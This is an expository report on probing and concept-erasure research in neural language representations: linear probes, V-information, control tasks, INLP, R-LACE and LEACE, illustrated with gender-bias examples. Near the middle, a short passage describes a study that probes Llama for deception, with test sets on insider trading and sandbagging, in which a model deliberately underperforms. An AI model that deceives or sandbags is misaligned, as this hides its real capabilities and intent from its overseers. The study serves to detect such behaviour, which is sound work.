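# What Ryan Cotterell's probing and erasure research implies for understanding and editing models

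## Probing, erasure and the assumption that concepts are linear

Probing and concept erasure are two methods for finding out what a neural network's internal vectors contain. When a network processes a text, each layer computes a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers, called the network's *representation* of the text at that layer. Training sets these numbers, and nobody gives them a meaning in advance. In probing, a researcher trains a separate classifier, the *probe*, to predict a *concept* from the representations. A concept is any property that people can label, such as part of speech, grammatical number, or the gender of the person a text describes. In erasure, the researcher changes the representations until a specified class of classifiers can no longer predict the concept, to reduce bias or to see whether the network depended on the concept.

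Ryan Cotterell, a computer scientist at ETH Zürich, has co-written several papers on probing and erasure, usually with someone else as first author. *It's All in the Name* (Hall Maudslay, Gonen and colleagues, 2019) compared ways of reducing gender bias in word vectors. *Exploring the Linear Subspace Hypothesis in Gender Bias Mitigation* (Vargas and Cotterell, 2020) tested whether such bias has the simple geometry that most removal methods assume. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Tiago Pimentel and colleagues, 2020) reformulated probing using information theory. Shauli Ravfogel of Bar-Ilan University led three papers on erasure in 2022, with Yoav Goldberg and Cotterell among the co-authors: *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, *Kernelized Concept Erasure* and *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*. *LEACE* (Nora Belrose and colleagues, 2023) introduced an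 erasure method with an exact formula. Many of the experiments use word2vec and GloVe, which give each word one fixed vector, or BERT, a text encoder from 2018. These models are now outdated, but the papers' definitions and theorems do not depend on them.

### Reading a concept and deleting it

BERT turns a one-line professional biography, such as "She trained in Leeds and has worked as a surgeon for ten years," into a vector $x$ of 768 numbers. A linear classifier computes a weighted sum, $\theta^\top x + \phi$, and predicts "woman" when the sum is positive, so its boundary between women and men is flat. A nonlinear classifier, such as a small neural network, can have a curved boundary or separate the classes into several regions.

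The simplest form of erasure is projection. The researcher finds a direction $v$ of length one along which the biographies of women and men differ, and subtracts each vector's component along it:

$$x' = x - (v^\top x)\,v$$

Every biography now has the value zero along $v$ and is unchanged in every other direction. Several directions together span a *subspace*, and the same subtraction works for each of them.

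The usual dataset for this example is Bias in Bios, which De-Arteaga and colleagues released in 2019. It contains almost 400,000 English biographies from the web, each labelled with one of 28 occupations and a binary gender. Researchers use it to check whether an occupation classifier works differently for women and men. For single words, they commonly use the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which Caliskan and colleagues introduced in 2017. It measures how much closer one set of words, such as career terms, is to male names than to female names, and compares that with the same measurement for a second set, such as family terms. The difference is given as an effect size $d$, where zero means no association.

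To say how much a vector reveals about gender, the papers borrow three quantities. Write $X$ for the representation and $Z$ for the concept.

$$H(Z) = -\mathbb{E}[\log_2 p(Z)]$$

This is *entropy*, the uncertainty about gender before anyone looks at the vector. It is one bit if half the biographies describe women.

$$I(X;Z) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid X)$$

*Mutual information* is how much knowing the vector reduces that uncertainty, with no limit on how complex or slow the prediction method can be.

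$$I_V(X \to Z) = H_V(Z) - H_V(Z \mid X), \qquad H_V(Z \mid X) = \inf_{q \in V} \mathbb{E}[-\log_2 q(Z \mid X)]$$

*V-information* is the part of $X$'s information about $Z$ that the best predictor in a restricted family $V$ can extract. $H_V(Z)$ is the lowest uncertainty about $Z$ that predictors in $V$ can reach without seeing $X$. If $V$ contains only linear probes, and the best of them reduces the uncertainty from one bit to 0.3, the V-information is 0.7 bits. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) defined V-information in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, and they use an intercepted coded message to explain how it differs from mutual information. The message has high mutual information with the enemy's plans, since unlimited computation would break the code, but a reader without the key gets almost nothing from it. Decoding the message raises its V-information,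 but no processing of a vector can raise its mutual information with anything. Pimentel and colleagues' argument about BERT relies on this fact about mutual information.

### Readable, removable, used

Calling gender "linear" in a model can mean that a linear probe can read gender from the model's vectors, that deleting the subspace the probe relies on removes gender from those vectors, or that the model uses gender, through that subspace, to compute its output. Papers easily conflate these claims, but none of them implies another.

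Deleting the subspace from which a linear probe reads a concept can leave the concept recoverable, as a vector with three coordinates shows. Let $g$ be $+1$ for women and $-1$ for men, and let $s$ be $+1$ or $-1$ according to something unrelated (whether the biography mentions a degree), with all four combinations equally common. If the representation is $(g,\ s,\ gs)$, a linear probe can read gender perfectly from the first coordinate. Deleting that coordinate leaves $(s,\ gs)$, whose four possible values are the corners of a square, with women at two opposite corners and men at the other two. The average woman and the average man are now at the same point, so the best logistic regression gives the vector zero weight and the linear V-information is zero. But multiplying the two remaining coordinates still gives $g$ every time.

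Conversely, a linear probe of this kind extracts nothing about gender from $(s,\ gs)$ alone, but deleting the second coordinate removes gender completely.

Whether a model uses a concept is a separate question from whether a probe can find it or an edit can remove it. A later layer that predicts occupation may put zero weight on the first coordinate of $(g,\ s,\ gs)$, so that even a perfect probe finds information the model doesn't use. Or the layer may multiply the second and third coordinates, so that the model depends on gender even though deleting the readable coordinate doesn't change its output. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) also distinguishes the *formation* of a representation from its *use*, and notes that probing can support only claims about formation. It has no separate category for claims about removal, which are central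 to the erasure papers.

Even when a vector encodes every feature linearly, a probe that reads a feature accurately does not necessarily identify the direction to delete. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) separates the direction along which a model writes a feature from the direction along which a probe reads it. The two differ whenever features overlap. Suppose gender $g$ and occupation $o$ are each 0 or 1 and the vector is $(g+o,\ o)$. A probe reads gender exactly by subtracting the second coordinate from the first. Projecting out that reading direction, $(1,-1)$, turns both coordinates into $(g+2o)/2$, which has a different value for each combination of gender and occupation, so both can still be recovered. Projecting out the writing direction, $(1,0)$, removes gender and leaves occupation intact.

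### Vargas and Cotterell's test

Bolukbasi and colleagues introduced the linear assumption to bias research in 2016. They took vectors for pairs of words that differ mainly in gender, such as *man* and *woman* or *he* and *she*, subtracted each pair's mean, and ran principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions of greatest variation. The top directions formed the "bias subspace", which they removed by projection from words that should be neutral. This almost eliminated the bias on an analogy test, but the procedure didn't check whether a linear subspace was the right way to represent bias.

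Vargas and Cotterell checked by building a curved version of the method. A kernel is a similarity function $\kappa(z,w)$ that equals an ordinary inner product after some map has sent both vectors into a larger space, possibly one with infinitely many dimensions. A flat subspace there can correspond to a curved region among the original vectors. They ran the pair-centring and the PCA in the larger space and removed the bias directions there. The map itself never needs computing, because the corrected similarity of two words is

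$$\kappa(z,w) - \sum_k \beta_k(z)\,\beta_k(w)$$

where $\beta_k(w)$ is the position of word $w$ along the $k$-th bias direction. With a linear kernel this reduces to Bolukbasi's subspace and projection, which makes the comparison clean: if gender bias were curved in a way these kernels could catch, the curved versions should win. The price is that the method yields corrected similarities and not corrected vectors. Recovering vectors takes a further approximation.

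They ran four tests on word2vec and GloVe. One was WEAT. In another they counted the male words among each profession's 100 nearest neighbours after debiasing, and correlated the count with the profession's original lean towards *he* over *she*. For indirect bias they took the 5,000 most gendered words, trained a nonlinear classifier on 1,000 of them and had it guess the gender of the other 4,000. The last, SimLex-999, compares the vectors with human judgments of word similarity and so shows whether debiasing did damage. These are the GloVe results:

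| Test | Original | Linear | RBF kernel | Sigmoid kernel | Laplace kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WEAT effect size, career and family | 1.749 | 1.160 | 1.166 | 1.165 | 1.443 |
| Professions, correlation with original bias | 0.758 | 0.675 | 0.681 | 0.680 | 0.715 |
| Accuracy of gender classifier | 97.8% | 75.7% | 75.4% | 75.3% | 91.4% |
| SimLex-999 correlation | 0.302 | 0.298 | 0.298 | 0.298 | 0.305 |

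Two of the kernels matched the linear method almost exactly, and the Laplace kernel did worse on all three bias tests. Polynomial kernels up to the fourth degree made no real difference on WEAT. Vargas and Cotterell concluded that a linear subspace captures gender bias well and that Bolukbasi's assumption was justified.

The linear and kernelized methods performed about equally well, which doesn't establish that gender is encoded linearly. After linear debiasing, the classifier still guessed gender correctly three times in four, and the career–family association stayed statistically significant under every method in the table. Kernel PCA might also have missed curved structure, because it picks the directions in which the word pairs vary most, and these need not be the directions that best predict gender. Vargas and Cotterell limited their claim to their own kernelized extensions and allowed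 that a better nonlinear technique might exist. Two years later, *Kernelized Concept Erasure*, which Vargas co-wrote, reported a kernel classifier that recovered gender with over 99% accuracy after linear erasure. The 2020 result is decent evidence that a flat subspace was as good a target as the curved ones tried, but not that deleting the subspace removes gender.

### The same argument about large language models

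Researchers on large language models call the assumption that models represent concepts as directions the *linear representation hypothesis*. Lee and colleagues found 11 new papers using the phrase in 2023 and 447 in 2025. They distinguish a strong version, which says that all the features a model uses are linear directions, from a weak version, which says that some are. Counterexamples have refuted the strong version, but the weak version is nearly impossible to refute because its defenders can always reply that a counterexample is not one of the features they meant. Lee and colleagues propose tying each claim to one model, one layer, one concept and one dataset.

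Whether a representation looks linear can depend on which concept a researcher probes for. In a small model trained on the board game Othello, linear probes for "black piece or white piece" reached only 62–75% accuracy, while probes for "my piece or the opponent's" reached 99%. A researcher who tried only the first labelling would have reported that the representation was nonlinear.

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) try to make the hypothesis exact in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*. They start from pairs of output words that differ in only one concept, such as *king* and *queen*, and call the concept linear if the differences between their vectors all point the same way. They prove that this shared direction acts as a linear probe on the model's final vector, and that adding a matching direction to that vector shifts the target concept in the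 output without changing independent concepts. In LLaMA-2 with 7 billion parameters, they found such a direction for 26 of the 27 concepts they tried, all except the relation between a thing and its part. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park et al.) later extended the theory to categories without a natural opposite, such as "is an animal", and tested over 900 concepts.

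The theory covers only the last layer, as Lee and colleagues stress, whereas probes and interventions tend to work best in the middle of the network. Park, Choe and Veitch themselves show that training does not determine which directions are perpendicular, because one can stretch and skew the final vectors and adjust the output weights to compensate, without changing any prediction. Orthogonal projection, the basic tool of erasure, therefore depends on a choice of geometry that the model's behaviour does not determine. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) makes the related point that the linear representation hypothesis is a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they treat as the same.

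*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known challenge to the assumption that models represent each concept along a single direction. It calls a feature irreducible if no rotation or shift splits it into independent parts, or into parts that never occur together. Latitude and longitude, for example, can be split. The paper found that the days of the week are irreducible. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, they lie in calendar order around a circle, as do the months. Moving a prompt's day to another point on the circle in early layers of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B changed the answer to questions like "two days from Monday" almost as much as replacing the entire layer.

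This is less of a problem for erasure than it sounds. The circle lies in a plane, as Engels and colleagues say, and a plane is a linear subspace, so projection can delete it. A linear probe can also separate seven points on a circle. Erasure fails when it deletes one direction on the assumption that the concept has only one.

Work from 2026 suggests that curved features are common. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) describes a model that tracks a running count along a rippling curve in a low-dimensional subspace. Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, found that the direction that best reads off a distribution's mean rotates as the mean changes, so a probe needs at least two dimensions. Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026), in *Sky sphere representation in language models*, decoded a map of the night sky from most of the roughly 100-billion-parameter open models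 they tried, with median errors as low as 12 to 21 degrees. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, intervened on representations and found that moving one along such a curve smoothly changed the model's colour names and temperature descriptions.

But a curve can fit the data without the model using it. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested whether positions between the days on the weekday circle mean anything, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B. Engels and colleagues had seen "very early on Monday" shift towards Sunday, which suggested that the circle tracks time continuously. Gupta and colleagues reproduced the shift but found that phrases like "very rainy" cause one of similar size. In a causal test, moving a weekday's representation halfway to its neighbour along the circle changed the hour the model predicted by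 less than 0.02 hours, while a push of equal size in a direction outside the circle's plane changed it by one to two hours. In this model, the weekdays behave like seven separate states arranged in a ring, and time of day is represented elsewhere.

They also cite work by Feucht and colleagues (2026) in which Llama answers questions about cyclic concepts by base-10 addition, without computing on the circle. This seems to contradict the interventions of Engels and colleagues, but the two results may be compatible. Engels and colleagues replaced everything outside the circle's plane with averages and showed that the plane alone gives later layers enough information to identify which day the prompt named, but they did not establish how those layers then do the addition.

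## What a probe can and cannot show

A linear probe recovers no information about gender from the vector $(s,\ gs)$ in the previous section, but a small neural network recovers all of it because it can learn to multiply. A researcher's conclusion about that vector therefore depends on the probe. By 2020 many researchers preferred simple probes, because a powerful one might learn the task itself. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) argued for using the most powerful probe available, then showed that their argument implies probing reveals little about the model.

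### The argument for the most powerful probe

The argument starts from a definition. Researchers describe probing as finding out how much information a representation contains about a concept, and Pimentel and colleagues take the natural measure of that to be the mutual information $I(X;Z)$. Nobody can compute it directly, because it depends on the true probability of each label given each vector. But a probe $q$ gives an estimate. Its cross-entropy, which is its average surprise in bits at the correct labels, has two parts:

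$$H_q(Z\mid X) = H(Z\mid X) + \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot\mid X)\,\|\,q(\cdot\mid X)\big)\big]$$

The first part is the uncertainty that would remain even for a perfect predictor. The second is the probe's own error, the distance between its probabilities and the true ones, which is never negative. It follows that

$$I(X;Z) \ \ge\ H(Z) - H_q(Z\mid X)$$

Every probe gives a lower bound on the mutual information between the representation and the concept, and a better probe gives a tighter bound. So the right probe is the one that predicts best on held-out data, however complex it is. On this view, it makes no sense to ask whether the representation encodes the concept or the probe has merely learned the task, because a probe can only learn to predict labels from vectors that contain information about them.

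The trouble comes from the rule that processing cannot add mutual information. BERT's vectors are a function of the sentence $S$, so they cannot contain more information about syntax than the sentence does. Pimentel and colleagues then assume that BERT never gives two different sentences, or two positions in a sentence, the same vector. This is a mild assumption: there are only countably many sentences and uncountably many possible vectors, so an exact coincidence has essentially no chance of happening (if one ignores rounding). Someone with unlimited computing power could then work back from the vectors to the sentence, and working back is also processing:

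$$I(S;Z) \ \ge\ I(\mathrm{BERT}(S);Z) \ \ge\ I(\mathrm{BERT}^{-1}(\mathrm{BERT}(S));Z) \ =\ I(S;Z)$$

The two ends are equal, so the middle term equals them too. BERT's vectors therefore contain exactly as much information about syntax as the sentence does, and a researcher knows this before training any probe.

The proof doesn't depend on what BERT learned. A network with random weights would get the same score if it represented different sentences differently. A perfect probe would therefore measure how well English sentences determine properties such as parts of speech, which is a fact about English. *Probing artificial neural networks* (2021) compares this to a problem neuroscientists call "decoding from the retina". A good enough decoder could identify objects from retinal signals, but that doesn't mean the retina recognises objects.

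### Control functions and gain

Pimentel and colleagues still wanted a baseline for their estimates. They defined a *control function* $c$, which discards part of what is in a representation, and measured how much information the discarded part had supplied. Their control functions keep the identity of the word, drop the rest of the sentence, and replace the BERT vector with a fixed vector for that word. The fixed vector comes either from fastText, an older model with one vector per word, or from a one-hot code, which only says which word it is. The difference is the *gain*:

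$$\mathcal{G} = I(X;Z) - I(c(X);Z) = H(Z\mid c(X)) - H(Z\mid X)$$

For English parts of speech, the entropy of the tags is 3.61 bits. The best probe on BERT's vectors leaves 0.23 bits of uncertainty, and the best probe on fastText's leaves 0.39. BERT's gain is 0.16 bits over fastText, or 4.4% of the tag entropy, and 0.41 bits over one-hot vectors, or 11.4%. Most English words are not very ambiguous, so context matters for only a small share of them, such as *love*, which can be a noun or a verb.

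The experiment tested multilingual BERT in eleven languages. For each estimate, Pimentel and colleagues trained 50 neural networks with randomly chosen settings and kept the one that did best on validation data. On parts of speech, BERT beat fastText in only five languages (Czech, English, Korean, Marathi and Urdu), and by less than 9% in each. On dependency labels, which name the grammatical relation between two words, such as subject or object, BERT beat fastText in all eleven, by margins ranging from 1% in Turkish to 12% in English.

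In the other six languages the part-of-speech gain came out negative. The Turkish probe left 0.36 bits of uncertainty given BERT and only 0.23 given fastText. Theory forbids this, because anyone who can recover the word from BERT's vector can look up its fastText vector. But the experiment compares two imperfect probes, and each brings its own error:

$$\mathcal{G}_{\text{estimated}} = \mathcal{G} + \text{error of the fastText probe} - \text{error of the BERT probe}$$

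The estimated gain falls below zero when the BERT probe's error exceeds the fastText probe's by more than the true gain. This happens easily when the probe has to learn to recognise each word from vectors that change with every sentence and has only a limited number of labelled words to learn from.

The same formula also makes the positive gains uncertain. Each estimate of mutual information is a lower bound, but the difference between two lower bounds does not bound the true gain, which for English could be above or below 0.16 bits. The experiment actually measured how much a neural network could learn to extract from a given treebank. Pimentel and colleagues acknowledged this and called for a rigorous definition of "ease of extraction", but did not attempt one.

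### Measuring ease of extraction

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, had already tried to distinguish what a probe finds in a representation from what it memorises. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same in every sentence. No representation can encode these tags in advance, so a probe can predict them only by memorising them. They defined a probe's *selectivity* as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this *control task*.

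They tested probes on ELMo, a text encoder from 2018. A linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on real parts of speech and 71.2% on random tags, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A neural network with one hidden layer reached 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5 points. The network's 0.1-point advantage on the real task could easily come from its greater capacity to memorise. Selectivity can also rank layers differently than accuracy does. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but its selectivity was higher on the second.

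Pimentel and colleagues objected that a control task removes the ambiguity that makes tagging interesting, since *love* would always get the same tag, and that the ideal solution to such a task is a lookup table. Choosing probes by selectivity favours those that are bad at memorising, although learning a language involves a lot of memorising. This is a good objection to using selectivity to pick a probe, but a weaker one to using it as a check, because a researcher who knows that a probe scored 92.8% on random tags will read less into its 97.3% on real ones.

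Accuracy also doesn't show how easily the probe learned the labels. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measured this as the length of a message. Alice and Bob both have the vectors, but only Alice has the labels, which she must send to Bob. She sends a small first batch uncompressed, and both train the same probe on it. Alice then uses the probe's predictions to compress the next batch, and they retrain on everything sent so far, repeating this until Bob has all the labels. The total number of bits sent is the *description length*, which is short if the probe learns the labels from few examples.

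On ELMo's first layer, Voita and Titov's probe reached 97.5% accuracy on real tags and 91.9% on random ones, but the description lengths were 96 and 515 kilobits. On the input layer, where each word has one fixed vector, accuracy was higher for the random tags (96.3% against 93.7%), but the real tags still had the shorter description length, at 173 kilobits against 302. A second version of the method, which counts the bits needed to send the probe's weights, gave results consistent with these.

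In a third reply, *Conditional probing* (2021), Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues accept the 2020 theorem but reject its premise that the goal of probing is to estimate mutual information. They point out that a function assigning each sentence a serial number preserves as much mutual information as BERT does, although serial numbers would be a poor basis for learning syntax. They instead use V-information, which can increase as a network processes a sentence, and treat the choice of the family $V$ as a hypothesis about how the network encodes the concept.

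Subtracting a baseline's score from a representation's score penalises the representation for lacking anything the baseline has, even if it contains something new. *Conditional probing* instead compares a probe given both the baseline and the representation with a probe given only the baseline. In RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, part-of-speech information had seemed to fade in the later layers. With the input word vectors as the baseline, linear probes showed that only the information already available from those vectors faded, while the information that came from context lasted much deeper into the network.

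V-information gives the clearest answer to Pimentel and colleagues, but it doesn't tell anyone which family of predictors to choose.

### Limits on complexity, data and architecture

Cotterell's group proposed three ways to restrict the probe. In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) trained many probes, ranging from simple to complex, and plotted the best accuracy at each level of complexity. The area under this curve, called the Pareto hypervolume, summarises how well a representation works for probes across that range.

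In the first results, fastText and even one-hot vectors implausibly beat BERT at part-of-speech tagging with linear probes, at every level of probe complexity, in Basque, Finnish and Turkish. The paper attributes this to the task being too easy, since a dictionary built from the training labels tags 86% of English words correctly. On full dependency parsing, where the probe must recover the structure of the whole sentence, BERT scored 0.57 in English and fastText 0.40. The curves of accuracy against complexity still depend on how one measures complexity, which the paper calls an open problem.

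Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, limited the data instead. Their measure is the information that an idealised learner can extract after seeing $N$ labelled examples, $d_N$:

$$I_\theta(X \to Z \mid d_N) = H_\theta(Z\mid d_N) - H_\theta(Z\mid X, d_N)$$

Each term is the learner's cross-entropy, measured against the true distribution. The information starts at zero. With unlimited data, it approaches the mutual information if the learner's family of models includes the true distribution, and the V-information if it doesn't. With limited data, processing a sentence can make it more informative. The information can also be negative, since a learner with few examples may predict worse with a vector than without one.

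Given very little data, probes using BERT, RoBERTa and a smaller relative called ALBERT predicted English dependency labels worse than the label frequencies alone did, because the probes overfitted the models' long vectors. Probes using fastText still did better than the label frequencies. The learning curves also showed that, contrary to the Pareto paper's conclusion, part-of-speech tagging does distinguish between representations when labelled examples are scarce, so the problem had been the paper's measure of complexity.

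The third proposal, from Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2022) in *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle*, is to measure how much information a component could extract by using a probe with exactly that component's form. They chose the attention head, the part of a transformer that combines information from different words, and trained new heads to reconstruct syntax trees. A head trained on the output of BERT's seventh layer extracted 28.0 of an estimated 31.2 bits of information about an English sentence's tree. The result did not hold for an untrained network of the same design.

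This choice of $V$ is the least arbitrary in the dispute because it comes from the network under study, but it gives only an upper limit on what the component uses. When the group replaced the newly trained attention weights with BERT's own, no single head produced anything close to a syntax tree. The heads might produce one jointly, and the paper leaves open whether BERT uses the syntax that its heads could extract.

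In *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection*, Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell (2020) studied where in the vector a concept can be found. They fitted a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution to the vectors for each value of a grammatical feature. This kind of probe needs training only once and can then make predictions from any subset of the vector's coordinates. Across 36 languages, about 35 of BERT's 768 coordinates were enough on average to recover a reasonable share of the information about features such as tense and number. The other 733 coordinates may also contain this information, so deleting the 35 would not necessarily remove it.

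### The same dilemma for causal methods

Many researchers responded to the limits of probing by intervening on the model instead. One method, *causal abstraction*, tests whether a network implements a proposed algorithm. The researcher learns a reversible function, the *alignment map*, that rewrites a layer's vector in new coordinates, some of which stand for a variable in the algorithm. They replace those coordinates with the values computed from another input, map the vector back, and run the rest of the network. If the output changes as it would under the algorithm, that counts as evidence that the network implements it. Most studies allow only linear alignment maps.

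Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) dropped that restriction in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. The group, which includes Pimentel but not Cotterell, proved that under certain conditions, unrestricted maps can perfectly align any algorithm for a task with any network that solves it. The conditions include that every layer can produce every output and that the algorithm's steps can fit the order of the network's layers. Each layer must also give every input a different vector, which the 2020 theorem about BERT assumes too. Sutter and colleagues proved that transformers with random weights almost surely meet this last condition.

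The experiments used Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. In each sentence, one of two named people gives something to the other, and the model has to name the recipient. A nonlinear map aligned a simple algorithm for this task with randomly initialised models and matched the algorithm's predictions 100% of the time, although those models cannot do the task. For the largest model, linear maps came close to a perfect match only after training, and their accuracy roughly followed the model's progress on the task.

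Linear maps may miss anything the network encodes nonlinearly, while unrestricted maps can find an algorithm the network doesn't implement. Sutter and colleagues say the linear results seem more believable, but that they cannot formally justify this intuition. They did find that the nonlinear map failed when the test sentences used names that had not appeared in training, which is a useful warning sign. The theorem proves only that a perfect map exists, and gives no reason to expect that a map learned from examples will work on new ones.

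Current advice combines several of these ideas. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, recommends using simple probes, comparing results with those from random representations, and measuring description length. It urges caution when a neural network probe succeeds where a linear one fails. Control tasks are still in use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) tests probes that predict whether copying an internal state from a model's step-by-step reasoning into another run will succeed. Copying states from early in the reasoning succeeds more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. The control therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B outperform this control.

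### Probes on unfamiliar data

Even a simple, selective probe may have learned something peculiar to its training data. In *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) trained over 2,000 probes to predict whether a language model's answers were correct, and scored them on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On short answers from Llama-3.1-8B, a small neural network reading a middle layer scored 0.63 when the test data resembled its training data. The score fell to 0.46 when the training data came from a mix of other datasets, and to 0.32 when they came from one dataset for a different task. The probability that Llama assigned to its answer, which needs no training, scored 0.57 in all three cases.

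The vectors still contained the information, since linear probes did well when Stacey and colleagues trained and tested them on each dataset separately. But the relation between the vectors and correctness changed from one dataset to another, so a probe fitted to one dataset used the wrong direction on another.

Yoo and Skapars (2026) found in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* that this problem can be partly fixed for linear probes. They trained probes to detect deception in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and tested them on three datasets the probes had not seen. Restricting a probe to a few well-chosen principal components of the training data made it nearly as good as one trained on the test data. To find such components, they had a language model judge whether each one reflected deception in general, based on the examples that activated it most and least.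 This closed 78% of the gap on a dataset about insider trading, but only 25% on one about sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms. The directions that the original probes weighted most heavily seemed to encode surface features of the training set, so deleting those directions to erase deception might mostly erase the surface features.

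## What linear erasure removes and what can still be recovered

Even on familiar data, a probe's weights are a poor guide to what to delete. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP, 2020) trains a linear classifier, projects out the direction of its weights, and repeats until linear classifiers fail. In the earlier example, the vector's first coordinate adds gender to another property. We can write this vector as $(g+s,\ s)$, where $g$ is gender, $s$ is the other property, each is $+1$ or $-1$, and all four combinations are equally common. INLP first deletes the reading direction, $(1,-1)$, which leaves gender partly readable, so the next round deletes everything that remains, including $s$. Deleting the writing direction, $(1,0)$, would have removed gender in one step and kept $s$.

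### Erasure as a game

R-LACE, the method in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, finds such directions by solving a minimax game:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{P\in\mathcal{P}_k}\ \sum_n \ell\big(y_n,\ \theta^\top P x_n\big)$$

Here $\theta$ is the weight vector of a linear classifier, $\ell$ is its loss on the label $y_n$, and $P$ is an orthogonal projection that deletes $k$ dimensions. In this game, $\theta$ is chosen to lower the loss and $P$ to raise it. For linear regression, the exact solution is to delete the direction of covariance between the vectors and the labels, which is $(1,0)$ in the example above.

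Classification has no such formula, and the set of projections is awkward to search because the average of two projections is usually not a projection. R-LACE therefore searches a larger, convex set called the Fantope, which contains these averages, and takes alternating gradient steps on $\theta$ and $P$.

On GloVe vectors, deleting a single dimension with R-LACE reduced a linear classifier's accuracy on gender from 100% to about 50%, which is chance. INLP had not reduced accuracy to chance after deleting 20 dimensions, and deleting up to ten of Bolukbasi's principal components barely affected the classifier. But nonlinear classifiers still recovered gender after R-LACE with over 90% accuracy.

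### Equal means

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, replaced the search with a formula. It rests on the idea of *guardedness*: a representation guards a concept against a family of predictors if none of them does better than a predictor that ignores the representation. For linear predictors, Belrose and colleagues require this to hold for every convex loss, including squared error and the cross-entropy used in logistic regression. (A loss is convex if the loss at the average of two predictions never exceeds the average of their losses.) They proved that a representation linearly guards a concept exactly when every class has the same mean vector:

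$$\mathbb{E}[X\mid Z=i]=\mathbb{E}[X]\quad\text{for every class } i$$

To see why equal means are enough, take any linear predictor $\eta(x)=b+Ax$. Jensen's inequality states that for a convex loss, the average loss is at least the loss at the average prediction. Within class $i$ this gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}(\eta(X),i)\mid Z=i\big]\ \ge\ \mathcal{L}\big(b+A\,\mathbb{E}[X\mid Z=i],\,i\big)\ =\ \mathcal{L}\big(b+A\,\mathbb{E}[X],\,i\big)$$

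The right-hand side is the loss of a predictor that outputs $b+A\,\mathbb{E}[X]$ for every text, so no linear predictor can beat the best constant one. Conversely, suppose a constant prediction is optimal under cross-entropy. Then the slope of the loss with respect to the weights is zero at zero weights. That slope is proportional to the difference between one class's mean and the mean of the rest, so the means must be equal.

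Equal means are equivalent to zero covariance between the vector and the class labels. If $\Sigma_{XZ}$ is the matrix of these covariances, a map $x\mapsto Px+b$ achieves linear guardedness exactly when $P\,\Sigma_{XZ}=0$. Many maps satisfy this, including the one that sends every vector to zero. LEACE is the one that changes the vectors least in mean squared distance:

$$r(x)=x-W^{+}\,P_{W\Sigma_{XZ}}\,W\,\big(x-\mathbb{E}[X]\big)$$

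The matrix $W=(\Sigma_{XX}^{1/2})^{+}$ rescales the data so that the directions in which they vary are uncorrelated and each have variance one. The orthogonal projection $P_{W\Sigma_{XZ}}$ then picks out the part of the rescaled vector that correlates with the concept. $W^{+}$ undoes the rescaling, and the formula subtracts the result from the original vector.

The vector $(g+s,\ s)$ has mean zero and covariance

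$$\Sigma_{XX}=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

and gender correlates only with its first coordinate. LEACE maps $(x_1,x_2)$ to $(x_2,x_2)$, at a mean squared cost of $\mathbb{E}[(x_1-x_2)^2]=2+1-2=1$. Orthogonal projection gives $(0,x_2)$, at a cost of $\mathbb{E}[x_1^2]=2$. Both remove gender completely here. LEACE costs less because it fills the first coordinate with the best linear guess from the second, which restores the contribution of $s$.

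LEACE also avoids the problem Park and colleagues raised about orthogonal projection, which is that its result depends on a choice of geometry that the model's behaviour doesn't determine. The same LEACE formula minimises the change to the vectors under every distance that comes from an inner product. Stretching and skewing the vectors before applying LEACE gives the same result as doing so afterwards.

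On BERT's biography vectors, LEACE reduced logistic regression to chance by editing a single dimension, and ran about 100 times faster than R-LACE.

### Four clusters and a softmax

In the example $(s,\ gs)$ from the start of the report, women are at the corners $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$ of a square and men are at the other two. Both groups have mean $(0,0)$, so LEACE leaves every vector unchanged, and gender can still be recovered from which corner a vector is at.

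A softmax classifier with four classes can recover gender from these vectors. It computes one weighted sum per class and converts the sums into probabilities. If its weights are large multiples of $(1,1)$, $(-1,1)$, $(-1,-1)$ and $(1,-1)$, it assigns almost all the probability to the quadrant that contains the vector, and the quadrant determines gender. Each sum is linear and contains no linearly readable information about gender, but choosing the largest is a nonlinear step.

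Ravfogel and colleagues gave this counterexample in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* and generalised it to any data that flat boundaries can divide into regions with one label each. A language model's output layer may still be able to recover linearly erased information, because it feeds a softmax over the whole vocabulary. Earlier work had assumed that it could not because the layer is linear.

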